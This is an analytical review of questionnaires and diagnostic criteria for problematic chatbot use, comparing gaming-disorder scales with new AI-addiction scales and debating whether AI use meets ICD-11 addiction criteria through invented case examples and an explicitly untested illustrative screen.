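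Agreement was even weaker among 11,492 Chinese adolescents. In *A comprehensive measure assessing different types of problematic use of the internet*, Saffari, Chen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 with another gaming scale and 0.24 to 0.31 with the Bergen scale for social media.

The choice between ICD-11 and DSM-5 tools may matter less for research on groups. In *Network analysis of additional clinical features of (Internet) gaming disorder*, researchers gave six measures of gaming disorder to 1,009 people who played at least 13 hours a week. Measures based on either manual were similarly central in networks of symptoms and impairment. This finding is of little help to a counselling service deciding whom to invite for an interview, because the service needs to identify the right individuals.

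Researchers can also remove the harm requirement by scoring the questionnaire differently. *Measuring cue-elicited responding in the context of gaming and online shopping* averaged all 11 frequency answers. With this scoring, a person who answers "often" to the six questions on control and priority and "never" to the other five gets 1.6 out of 3, above the midpoint, without reporting any impairment or suffering.

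AI is not one of the five activities. *ACSID-11*, a web page by FOR2974, the German research unit that developed the form, lists translations into Italian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish but no version for chatbots. Making one would be easy, since the questions refer only to "the activity", but whoever does so should first rewrite the impairment question to ask what the person can no longer do.

### The Gaming Disorder Test

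The Gaming Disorder Test has four items, all about the past year: one for each of the three ICD-11 features and one for significant problems in life. Players answer each item from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and a total above 15 suggests gaming disorder, according to *Translation and Validation of the Gaming Disorder Test and Gaming Disorder Scale* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

A quarter of this test is about impairment, a larger share than in ACSID-11, but a player can reach the cutoff without reporting any. Answering "very often" to the first three items and "never" to the fourth, on impairment, gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16, which is enough. That result has some basis, because the player reports continuing to play despite negative consequences, but it doesn't follow the ICD-11 rule. A player who often has significant problems can still miss the cutoff, since answering "often" to three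 items and "sometimes" to the one on control gives 15.

Wu and colleagues tested a Taiwanese version on 608 university students and found an alpha of 0.90 and a single factor. *Reliability generalization Meta-Analysis and psychometric review of the Gaming Disorder test (GDT)* also reports one factor and good consistency across studies. People tend to answer the four items alike, so the total score gives little information about impairment in particular.

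The Japanese GAMES Test has a similar gap, although its makers based its cut-off on a survey that included face-to-face interviews. According to *The rate of patients screened positive for gaming disorder/Internet gaming disorder*, the test has two yes-or-no questions for each of four criteria and gives up to two points for hours played, with a cut-off of 5 out of 10. A player could score 6 without reporting any harm, with four points for control and priority and two for playing six hours every weekday.

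The Gaming Disorder Scale for Adolescents handles this better. It has separate thresholds for negative consequences, for other symptoms, and for how often gaming has been a problem, so a high symptom score can't make up for an absence of consequences. Paschke, Austermann and Thomasius (2020), in *Assessing ICD-11 Gaming Disorder in Adolescent Gamers*, tested the scale on 819 frequent gamers aged 10 to 17, each with a caregiver, and also looked at academic performance. An AI questionnaire could use the same design with its own wording.

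### Two AI scales with an impairment factor

Two AI scales published in 2026 each have a group of items with "impairment" in its name. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) presents the Generative Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale (GAI-AS), which was developed with 919 undergraduates. Its 18 items form four groups, called salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment.

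The article's main text defines the functional impairment group but does not print its five items. The definition is broader than the name suggests because it combines loss of control with negative academic, social or personal consequences. A student who keeps chatting longer than she meant to but passes everything could therefore get points for "functional impairment", and a reader couldn't tell from her score whether she was failing.

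Still, this group of items seems to measure something other than heavy reliance. In another survey of 803 students, its correlation with excessive dependency was only 0.34, so the two shared about 11% of their variation. How often students used AI explained 7.4% of the differences in salience but only 1.8% of those in functional impairment. Both results are good reasons to report the impairment score separately instead of only including it in a total. Isbulan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the scale with any outside measure, so it is unknown whether students with high impairment scores get worse marks or miss more classes.

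The Problematic and (Adaptive) AI Use Scale for University Students (PAIU-U) has 27 items, which its developers tested on 1,114 students. Students rate how often each item applies to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). One of the scale's five groups of items is called "loss of control and academic impairment". The table shows shortened versions of the items in that group, with the average answer to each.

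| Item | What it is about | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to limit AI use but can't keep it up | Impaired control | 1.70 |
| Continues even when AI clearly derails their workflow | Impaired control, some harm to work | 1.52 |
| Feels restless until able to use AI | Withdrawal | 1.50 |
| AI use has caused conflict with peers or instructors | Harm to relationships | 1.35 |
| AI use has harmed grades, deadlines or attendance | Lost functioning in study | 1.34 |

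Only the last item asks directly whether a student's studies have suffered, and it had the lowest average score of all 27. It and the item about conflict were also among those most weakly related to their group of items. This may be due more to the method than to the items themselves. Few students fail a course because of AI, and those who do may not feel restless without it, so an item about failing will tend to correlate poorly with the rest. Designers who keep only the items that correlate best with each other will therefore tend to drop the ones about serious harm.

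Another group of items covers reliance and lost ability. Some of these describe a loss, such as feeling less confident in writing or problem-solving than before using AI. Another is about feedback that the student's independent work is worse than their AI-assisted work. That would be true of most people with a good tool, and it doesn't show that the student's own ability has declined. A third group includes breaking course rules with AI, which is misconduct, but a student can cheat regularly without any loss of control or ability.

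Overall, PAIU-U measures heavy reliance and poor control far more than lost functioning. The total score combines all the items, and the one on grades and attendance counts for one twenty-seventh of it. A counsellor would do better to read that answer on its own.

### A worked screen

The screen below is an untested illustration. Its thresholds are guesses, and no one should use it to assess a real person. It borrows the idea of separate thresholds from the adolescent gaming scale. The question about duration follows *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, which introduced a four-item ICD-11 scale with one item on whether gaming had been a problem for over a year.

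| Question | What counts |
|---|---|
| 1. In the past 30 days, on how many days did you try to stop using a chatbot, or keep to a limit, and fail? | Four or more |
| 2. In the past 12 months, did any of these happen, for any reason? You failed or were failing a course; you lost a job or got a formal warning; a close relationship broke down; you missed work or classes every week through tiredness; you often went without meals or washing. | Any of them |
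| 3. How long did this problem last, or how long has it lasted so far? | Three months or more |
| 4. Was there a week or more when you hardly used chatbots? Did the problem get better, worse or stay the same? | For the interviewer |
| 5. What else was going on when the problem began, such as illness, low mood, a bereavement, longer working hours, drinking or another app? | For the interviewer |

The questionnaire has no total score. A person who meets the thresholds on the first three questions is offered a full assessment. Someone with a loss but no impaired control gets help with the loss, and someone with impaired control but no loss answers the questions again in three months. The last two questions don't change the result because people's answers about causes are too unreliable to rule anyone in or out.

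Ines, a hypothetical freelance translator, works with a chatbot for seven hours a day. She thinks about it a lot, opens it without meaning to, uses it more every month and gets irritable when it goes down before a deadline. But she stops at six, sleeps well and sees her friends.

Tom is a chemistry student who uses a role-play chatbot for about five hours a week, nearly all of it after midnight. On 12 nights last month he tried to stop at midnight and couldn't. He has missed five of nine morning labs and is failing the course. He might answer the 11 items of the PCUS as follows, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

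| Item, in short | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about it linger | 4 | 2 |
| Opens it without meaning to | 5 | 2 |
| Spends more and more time on it | 5 | 1 |
| Anxious or irritable without it | 4 | 1 |
| Uses it to relieve anxiety | 4 | 2 |
| Has failed to cut down | 1 | 4 |
| Has deceived others about use | 1 | 1 |
| Has lost interest in other activities | 1 | 1 |
| Puts off necessary tasks | 2 | 4 |
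| Excessive time despite problems | 1 | 3 |
| Short of sleep | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29** | **25** |

Any cut-off low enough to flag Tom would flag Ines too. On the worked screen, Ines reports no failed attempts to stop and no losses, so she needs no follow-up. Tom meets the first threshold with his 12 nights and the second with his course. His trouble has also lasted four months, so he is offered an assessment.

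He also told the interviewer that when his phone broke for ten days, he went to both laboratory sessions. That suggests the late-night chats affect his attendance, but he was also off social media while the phone was broken. He took on extra bar shifts the same month his attendance fell, and they may be the bigger cause.

Tom and Ines are invented examples to show the difference, and other people would rank in the expected order on both methods. Scoring only the four PCUS items about harm also provides part of the gain without a new screen. Tom scores 12 on those items and Ines scores 5.

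### What such a screen would miss

The most obvious drawback of requiring harm, such as a failed course, is that the screen identifies some people late. They may have been failing to cut down for months before anything went visibly wrong. Screening again after three months helps only if the person comes back. A service that wants to prevent harm, and has time to talk to many people who will turn out to be fine, could reasonably follow up with anyone who reports impaired control, even if they report no harm.

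People in severe distress who still get everything done would also go unnoticed, although distress can be enough for a diagnosis under the main ICD-11 entry. Adding a question about distress, as ACSID-11 does, would catch them, but it would also pick up more people who are unhappy for other reasons.

How much people lose depends partly on what they have to lose and who protects them. A retired man who chats all night has no job to lose or course to fail. A student whose parents wake him and drive him to class may keep attending, while Tom, who lives alone, doesn't. The screen would also miss students who get good coursework marks but have learned little, and programmers who can no longer write code unaided, unless they went on to fail a course or get a warning at work. Over-reliance therefore needs its own questions.

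Asking about losses "for any reason" spares people from judging causes, but it also counts losses that have nothing to do with AI. If 10% of students fail a course in a year and 10% regularly fail to keep to their limits with a chatbot, about 1% would do both even if the two were unrelated. In a university of 10,000, that is 100 students with no problem caused by AI, on top of any real cases. The interviewer has to tell the two groups apart, and the positive predictive value would be unknown until someone studied it.

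Asking whether things improve without the chatbot isn't decisive either. Some users will never have gone a week without one. A lonely person may feel worse at first after stopping, and a lost skill may take months of practice to regain, so a problem that doesn't ease could still have started with AI.

Before testing the screen on many people, its makers would need to find out what people understand by "hardly used" or "a close relationship broke down". Schmidt, Brandt and colleagues looked for misunderstandings in three established questionnaires, including the IGDT-10 and the Bergen scale, in *Think-aloud analysis of commonly used screening instruments for Internet use disorders*. The testing would then need a large sample, because serious losses combined with impaired control are probably rare. If 2% of students met all three thresholds, a survey of 1,000 would find only about 20 to interview.

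## Judging whether AI use can meet clinical criteria for addiction

A student who fails night after night to stop talking to a chatbot at midnight, and misses classes as a result, needs help whatever his problem is called. Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about whether it could be an addiction to AI. Some argue that nobody has shown such an addiction to exist, while others have proposed a diagnosis. They differ mainly over how much evidence is needed to recognize a new addiction, and over whether someone who uses a chatbot to cope with misery can be addicted to it.

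### The "AIholic" critique

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, warn against calling intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. They count at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and existing studies don't provide it. They see the worry about ChatGPT as part of a long history of moral panics over new technologies, and fear it will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

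The comparison with earlier panics is the weakest part of the critique. People have overreacted to many technologies, but they also worried about video games in the 1980s, and gaming disorder is now a diagnosis in ICD-11. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't predict the results from them. The criticism of the scales is fair but limited, because items borrowed from drug research can neither establish a new disorder nor rule one out.

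The main argument against treating AI use as a clinical addiction is the lack of evidence, and it has held up fairly well. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications on dependence and related kinds of engagement with conversational AI. Only 22 reported original data, and Yan rated the evidence as moderate in six of these and weaker in the other 16. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of how people react when an AI companion changes or disappears, also finds that the evidence doesn't establish that emotional dependency on these companions is a clinical disorder.

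However, researchers have rarely measured impairment in chatbot users with more than a few self-report questions, so they were unlikely to find a disorder even if there is one. The critique supports the conclusion that nobody has shown people to be addicted to ChatGPT, but not the stronger claim in its title that people are not becoming addicted.

The list of requirements is also stricter than ICD-11 if it requires every patient to show both distress and impairment, because either can be enough under ICD-11's main entry for gaming disorder.

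### The exclusion criteria

The standard behind the critique comes from Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* They define a behavioural addiction, roughly, as repeated behaviour that causes significant harm or distress, impairs the person's functioning and persists over time. To this they add four exclusions. A behaviour is not an addiction if:

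- another disorder, such as depression, explains it better
- the impairment results from a wilful choice, as in high-level sport
- the person is intensely involved for a long period, at the expense of other parts of life, but without significant impairment or distress
- the behaviour is a way of coping

Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, replied that these rules would leave few drug users with a diagnosis of addiction, because many people drink to cope, many also have another disorder, and everyone chose to start. He doesn't object to the exclusion for intense but harmless involvement, which only repeats the definition's requirement of harm.

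His objection about choice confuses choosing to start with choosing to continue. A professional cyclist may seriously damage her knees and her marriage by training, yet still be able to retire when she decides to. Someone with an alcohol addiction chose the first drink but can no longer reliably refuse the next one. The exclusion makes sense if it covers only people who could stop if they wanted to, but the requirement of impaired control already excludes them.

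Griffiths is right that using AI to cope should not rule out a diagnosis. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users with severe psychological distress. A rule against diagnosing people who use AI to cope would therefore exclude many of those most likely to develop problems.

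A hypothetical widower begins talking to a chatbot at night after his wife dies. Two years later he has lost his job because of these conversations, and every week he tries to stop and fails. If he had been drinking instead, having started out of grief would not rule out a diagnosis of addiction.

Using AI to cope shouldn't count as a symptom of addiction. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* concludes that going online to change one's mood doesn't distinguish people with a disorder from people without one, though it may play a part in how an addiction develops. A clinician could reasonably ignore why someone started when diagnosing addiction, then use that reason to plan treatment.

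The exclusion for other disorders is easier to defend than Griffiths suggests. A doctor can diagnose depression and alcohol addiction in the same person. The exclusion applies when the other disorder better explains the behaviour, for example when someone in a manic episode chats with an AI for ten nights in a row and loses interest once the episode ends. Whether another disorder better explains the behaviour is a common question with AI use, because depressed and anxious people seem more likely to become dependent on AI later, as Huang and colleagues found among Chinese adolescents.

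Griffiths concedes that most published prevalence rates for behavioural addictions are arguably inflated, because questionnaires built from his six components have cut-offs that don't require all six.

Tunney and James, in *Criteria for conceptualizing behavioral addiction*, agree with Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues that impairment is necessary, but they doubt that it is enough. They propose also testing whether people continue after the reward has gone. Some gamblers keep playing long after they have stopped winning, and people dependent on alcohol keep drinking long after they stop enjoying it. By this test, a man who opens a role-play app every night even though the stories now bore him is more likely to be addicted than one who still loves them.

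The test is hard to apply to chatbots because they rarely stop being rewarding. An update that makes a companion chatbot colder could serve as a natural experiment, but users who stay may be hoping the old version comes back.

### The case for a new disorder

Kooli and colleagues (2025) proposed a new diagnosis, generative AI addiction disorder. The idea has also reached general readers through *Is AI Our New Addiction?* (2025), a series of posts from the University of Chicago that describes AI addiction as a new threat to mental health and draws on research into "Generative Artificial Intelligence Disorder". To establish it as a diagnosis, researchers would still have to show that two clinicians interviewing the same person usually agree on the diagnosis, that the problem lasts, and that existing diagnoses don't already cover it.

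Another argument concerns the product itself. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) point out that ChatGPT responds seriously to every question, remembers earlier conversations and adjusts to what the user likes. It offers support with almost no social downside, whereas friends can be busy or disappointing. Users may also become so absorbed that they lose track of time, which the paper links to tolerance and to conflict with other priorities.

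These are plausible reasons why people might use ChatGPT a lot, but they are less convincing as signs of addiction, since people also lose track of time when reading a good novel. Yankouskaya and her co-authors say they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependence, without focusing on formal diagnostic criteria, and that relying on ChatGPT for company doesn't inherently lead to addiction.

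*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), published in the magazine Psychiatric Times, gives the most alarmed account. It compares free chatbots to the free samples a drug dealer gives out in a schoolyard and calls dependence on chatbots "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". That claim is surprising because chatbots had been widely available for only three years. Research on other activities also gives some reason to doubt it. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several potentially addictive behaviours was often temporary.

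The commentary's clinical advice is more cautious. It says it is "far too early" to add chatbot diagnoses to the manuals because there are so few systematic studies. It recommends instead that clinicians ask about chatbots when a patient develops new symptoms or old ones get worse. This matches the position of Ciudad-Fernández and his co-authors on a formal diagnosis.

### What the Reddit posts can show

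Shen and colleagues present their Reddit study partly as a response to the "AIholic" critique. They sorted the symptoms and identified three types of addiction.

| Type | Entries | What users do | What draws them in | Problem often mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Immerse themselves in invented stories, often preferring them to real life | Escape, or contact with an admired character or celebrity | Excessive daydreaming |
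| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treat the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative | Intimacy, or free "therapy" | Loneliness |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Ask open-ended questions compulsively | Endless, instant answers | None stood out |

The other 110 entries had no clear type. The small number of question-askers may reflect where the researchers looked as much as how common the problem is.

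Some entries describe what the critics say is missing. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop. Another eventually lost all real interest in anything except the bots. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, Shen and colleagues found relapse in 45 and conflict with work, study or other parts of life in even more.

Posts like these are good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as out of control and harmful. They also help questionnaire designers, who might not otherwise think to ask about daydreaming. But Shen and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the sample was almost certain to contain symptoms of addiction and can't show how common those symptoms are.

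The posts also don't show that the writers would qualify for a diagnosis. Few people writing on Reddit mention how long a problem has lasted or which other disorders they have, and one person may have written several of the posts. The three coders agreed well about what the posts described, but they weren't judging whether the writers were ill. Similarly, many members of a forum for people who believe they can't tolerate wheat would report stomach pain, but it would take medical tests to find out which of them had coeliac disease.

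### The man with five virtual lovers

A published case report gives more detail than most of the posts, and a psychiatrist was involved in the treatment. In *ChatGPT Addiction*, Lin (2024) described dual parasocial interaction, in which someone becomes infatuated with both a real celebrity and AI characters based on that celebrity. As Vasiliu recounts the case, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression, but no earlier addictions, gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of his idol. Through daily role-play he created five virtual lovers based on her, and he spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress.

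As he and the psychiatrist had agreed, he replaced the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and he ruled out romantic themes. Over the next ten days he gradually improved.

The harm to the man's sleep and work is the kind that counts under ICD-11, but the evidence that he was addicted is weaker. Vasiliu's summary mentions no failed attempts to stop, and the man could change how he used ChatGPT as soon as he had a plan. He also got better while still talking to AI characters. This suggests that his trouble came mainly from the infatuation, which the chatbot made worse.

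Ten days is a short follow-up, though, and people with addictions often do well for the first ten days. His depression could also have been lifting for other reasons. A follow-up at six months would have been far more informative, especially if it had covered whether the lovers had returned.

### Views in between

Vasiliu takes a middle position, placing chatbot use on a spectrum from ordinary use to something like addiction. He proposes four provisional features for recognising problematic use:

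- loss of control, shown by failed attempts to cut down
- functional impairment in study, work or social life
- emotional reliance, meaning use of the chatbot to manage mood or cope with distress
- persistence despite knowing about the negative consequences

Vasiliu presents these signs as a guide for clinicians and researchers, not as criteria for a disorder. Three of them are close to ICD-11 criteria, but emotional reliance is not. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues treat coping as a reason not to diagnose an addiction, while Vasiliu counts it as a sign of a problem.

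Vasiliu also says only that "several" features should be present. A depressed woman who talks to a chatbot for comfort and is doing badly at work might seem to have two of them, even if she could stop using the chatbot whenever she chose. Requiring loss of control in every case would exclude people like her. It would also fit Vasiliu's view that much problematic use may be a way of coping with something else rather than a separate disorder.

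*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 original studies of robots and chatbots by a team led by clinical psychologist Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

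Attachment here means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it often does not by itself count as attachment. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used the companion app Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures could equally describe lonely people who had found some comfort or people with an addiction.

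The review is based on only 12 studies. They cover a mix of physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, so only some concern the products people worry about now. The records of the original search were lost, and Dolan reports that the team later verified every source, removing two and adding one they had overlooked. The set is not exhaustive, so stronger evidence could exist outside it, although Yan's larger collection contained little of it.

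### Three users and the ICD-11 elements

The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder can be tried out on AI use by replacing "gaming" with "using AI". The three people below are invented.

Leah, a receptionist, has had an AI partner on a companion app for 14 months and talks to it for about five hours every evening. She has deleted the app six times and reinstalled it within two days each time. She has stopped seeing her friends and left her choir. Late nights on the app repeatedly made her late for work, and she lost her job. She now uses the app during the day too.

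Omar, an economics student, has had a chatbot write his coursework for a year. It takes him less than an hour a day, and he spends the time he saves on football and friends. He failed two supervised exams because he had learned so little, but he still hands in the chatbot's essays and has never tried to stop.

Ruth, a programmer, has spent nine hours a day directing AI coding tools for the past two years. She gets irritable during outages and has noticed that she writes code less fluently without help. She closes her laptop at six and doesn't miss the tools at weekends.

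| ICD-11 element | Leah | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Increasing priority over other interests and activities | Yes | No | No |
| Continuing or escalating despite negative consequences | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if her skills are declining |
| Marked distress or significant impairment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normally at least 12 months | Yes | Yes | Long enough, but the other elements are missing |

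Leah meets every ICD-11 element. A clinician would still need to check whether depression began before the late nights and better explains them. If not, there seems to be little reason to treat five hours a day with a chatbot differently from five hours a day with a game. AI use can therefore meet the ICD-11 elements, but nobody seems to have done the interview studies needed to find out whether real people meet them, and how many.

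Omar is the second most harmed of the three, after Leah, but he doesn't qualify because ICD-11 requires all three of its main features and he doesn't show them all. His problem is over-reliance, and probably cheating. He would need a different assessment if he began every essay determined to write it himself but opened the chatbot anyway. Even then, a clinician would have to distinguish impaired control from the ordinary temptation to avoid hard work.

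Ruth uses AI far more than the other two but has the weakest case for a diagnosis. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* cites other researchers' warnings that doing something often or in large amounts isn't enough to make it an addiction. If Ruth got up at three every morning to check on her coding tools, and her partner left after she had repeatedly promised to stop, she might meet the elements, but the clinician would have to ask whether the activity was using AI or working. If she had got up just as often to check her email before AI arrived, the tool is probably not the main problem.

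### Tolerance and withdrawal with a work tool

ICD-11 doesn't require tolerance or withdrawal, but many AI addiction questionnaires include items on them. Griffiths wants to keep both as core criteria because he thinks removing them could lead researchers to label even more leisure activities as addictions. But when AI is a work tool, including them can also cause ordinary use to be labeled as addiction, since people who are merely good at their jobs may seem to have both.

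Shen and colleagues found no tolerance in the traditional sense, but they suggest that chatbot users may show it differently, by opening more conversations or turning to the chatbot for more kinds of tasks and support. They draw on research in which gamers rarely said they needed more time and instead spoke of wanting new rewards and story outcomes.

This wider definition would make tolerance almost impossible to avoid. Ruth first used AI to fix bugs and now also uses it for testing, documentation and design, so she would meet it. Asking whether the *same* use has lost its effect would be more informative. If working code once satisfied her, but she now has the AI rewrite it ten times to get the same small thrill, that would be closer to tolerance.

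Ruth's irritability during outages is just as ambiguous. Anyone with a deadline gets annoyed when a tool they need breaks, so a clinician should ask how she feels when she has no work to do. If she is relaxed on a two-week holiday without AI, or calms down as soon as a colleague finishes the task for her, she was upset about the task. Restlessness that continued on holiday would look more like withdrawal.

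Among users of AI companions, withdrawal is hard to distinguish from grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. The Psychiatric Times commentary goes further, claiming that users who were furious at a new version of ChatGPT "were experiencing withdrawal and needed their fix". It is also possible that they were angry about losing a feature they liked.

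Clinicians might be able to tell these reactions apart by seeing what relieves them. Talking to a different chatbot might help a person who craves the activity, but is unlikely to help someone who misses one particular companion. This test won't always separate the two, because a bereaved person may also look for a substitute. It would still be more informative than a questionnaire item about feeling upset without AI.

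### The ICD-11 category for other addictive behaviours

ICD-11 names gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and it has a residual category for other addictive behaviours called "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". The wider section covers substances and "specific repetitive rewarding and reinforcing behaviors", in the wording quoted by *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*. In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg describes addiction across this section using the same three features that define gaming disorder. Disorders due to addictive behaviours also involve distress or dysfunction.

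A psychiatrist who found all of this in Leah could in principle use the residual category now, without waiting for the WHO to list AI use. The manuals change slowly. The work group on addictive behaviours dates from 2014, ICD-11 came out in 2022, and the full diagnostic requirements followed in 2024 (Saunders, 2025, *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11*).

One psychiatrist's judgement about one patient doesn't establish a new type of addiction, however. Brand and colleagues have proposed three tests for deciding which behaviours belong in the category, and *Does nose spray addiction exist?* summarises them:

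1. Empirical evidence shows that the behaviour is clinically relevant and leads to negative consequences and functional impairment in daily life.
2. Current theories of addiction describe and explain the behaviour well.
3. Empirical evidence suggests that the psychological and neurobiological mechanisms of other addictions are at work in it too.

AI use does not yet meet the criterion of clinical relevance. The Reddit entries and the case of the man with five virtual lovers suggest that some people are badly affected, but meeting the criterion would require a study that separately measured impairment in patients whom clinicians had interviewed.

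The test of theory is much easier to meet. Vasiliu argues that an established model of internet-use disorders, in which personal vulnerabilities combine with triggers and weakened self-control, could also apply to chatbots. That may not mean much, because theories of addiction are flexible. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found that overuse of decongestant nose spray fits all six of Griffiths's components.

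Evidence on mechanisms is the least developed. Vasiliu describes a proposal that unpredictable answers, instant replies, notifications and flattery could stimulate the brain's dopamine system, but it is based on a review of earlier literature rather than a direct test. Researchers could run one by playing a companion app's notification sound to people who can't control their use and to people who use the app just as much but can stop easily. If only the first group reported craving and found it hard to look away, that would be evidence of a mechanism seen in other addictions.

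The evidence for better-known proposed addictions is also incomplete. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* examined gaming, eating, sex, buying, working and exercise, and notes that the field lacks rigorous studies following people over time to see whether their problems and impairment last. If the lack of such studies is a reason to reject AI addiction, it is equally a reason to doubt addiction to work or exercise.

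### Overdiagnosis and untreated harm

A wrong diagnosis of addiction can lead to pointless treatment and distract a doctor from the depression or debt that made someone turn to a chatbot. Dismissing the possibility of addiction can also do harm, since Leah might then be told to use her phone less, which she has already tried six times. Clinicians seem to be seeing such problems. In Psychiatric Times' *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (2026), the psychiatrist Hector Colon-Rivera describes AI's growing influence on mental health and a widening range of problematic digital behaviours among patients.

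How sure a clinician needs to be depends on what they are about to do. Suppose an action benefits a person who has the problem by an amount B, and harms a person who doesn't by an amount C. On average, the action does more good than harm when the probability p that the person has the problem satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

The figures here are invented. If a course of therapy does 4 points of good for someone with the problem and 1 point of harm, in time, money and worry, to someone without it, it is worth offering once the chance that the person has the problem passes 20%. Asking a few questions about chatbots during an appointment might do 1 point of good and only 0.05 points of harm, so it would be worth doing above a chance of about 5%. A lasting diagnosis of addiction might do as much harm to the wrong person as good to the right one, so the clinician should be at least 50% sure before making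 it.

Based on these figures, clinicians should ask many patients about chatbots, offer therapy to fewer, and diagnose addiction in fewer still. Critics of the diagnosis could accept asking patients about chatbots, and supporters could accept a high threshold for diagnosis, but they would still disagree about how often patients reach that threshold, and only interview studies can settle that.

Treatment can begin before those studies are done, starting from what the chatbot does for the person. In the Reddit entries, 13 people found it helpful simply to cut down or quit, and 15 did not. Role-players often did better with replacements that offered similar pleasures, such as writing stories, drawing or taking up a character's hobby. People found such replacements helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. All four companion users who tried making real connections said it helped, but none of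 the three role-players who tried it said so.

These numbers are very small, and people who relapsed may have stopped posting. But a therapist can try the same idea with one patient and see within weeks whether it works. Leah could arrange to see a friend or go back to her choir on the evenings when she usually chats, and then delete the app for the seventh time.
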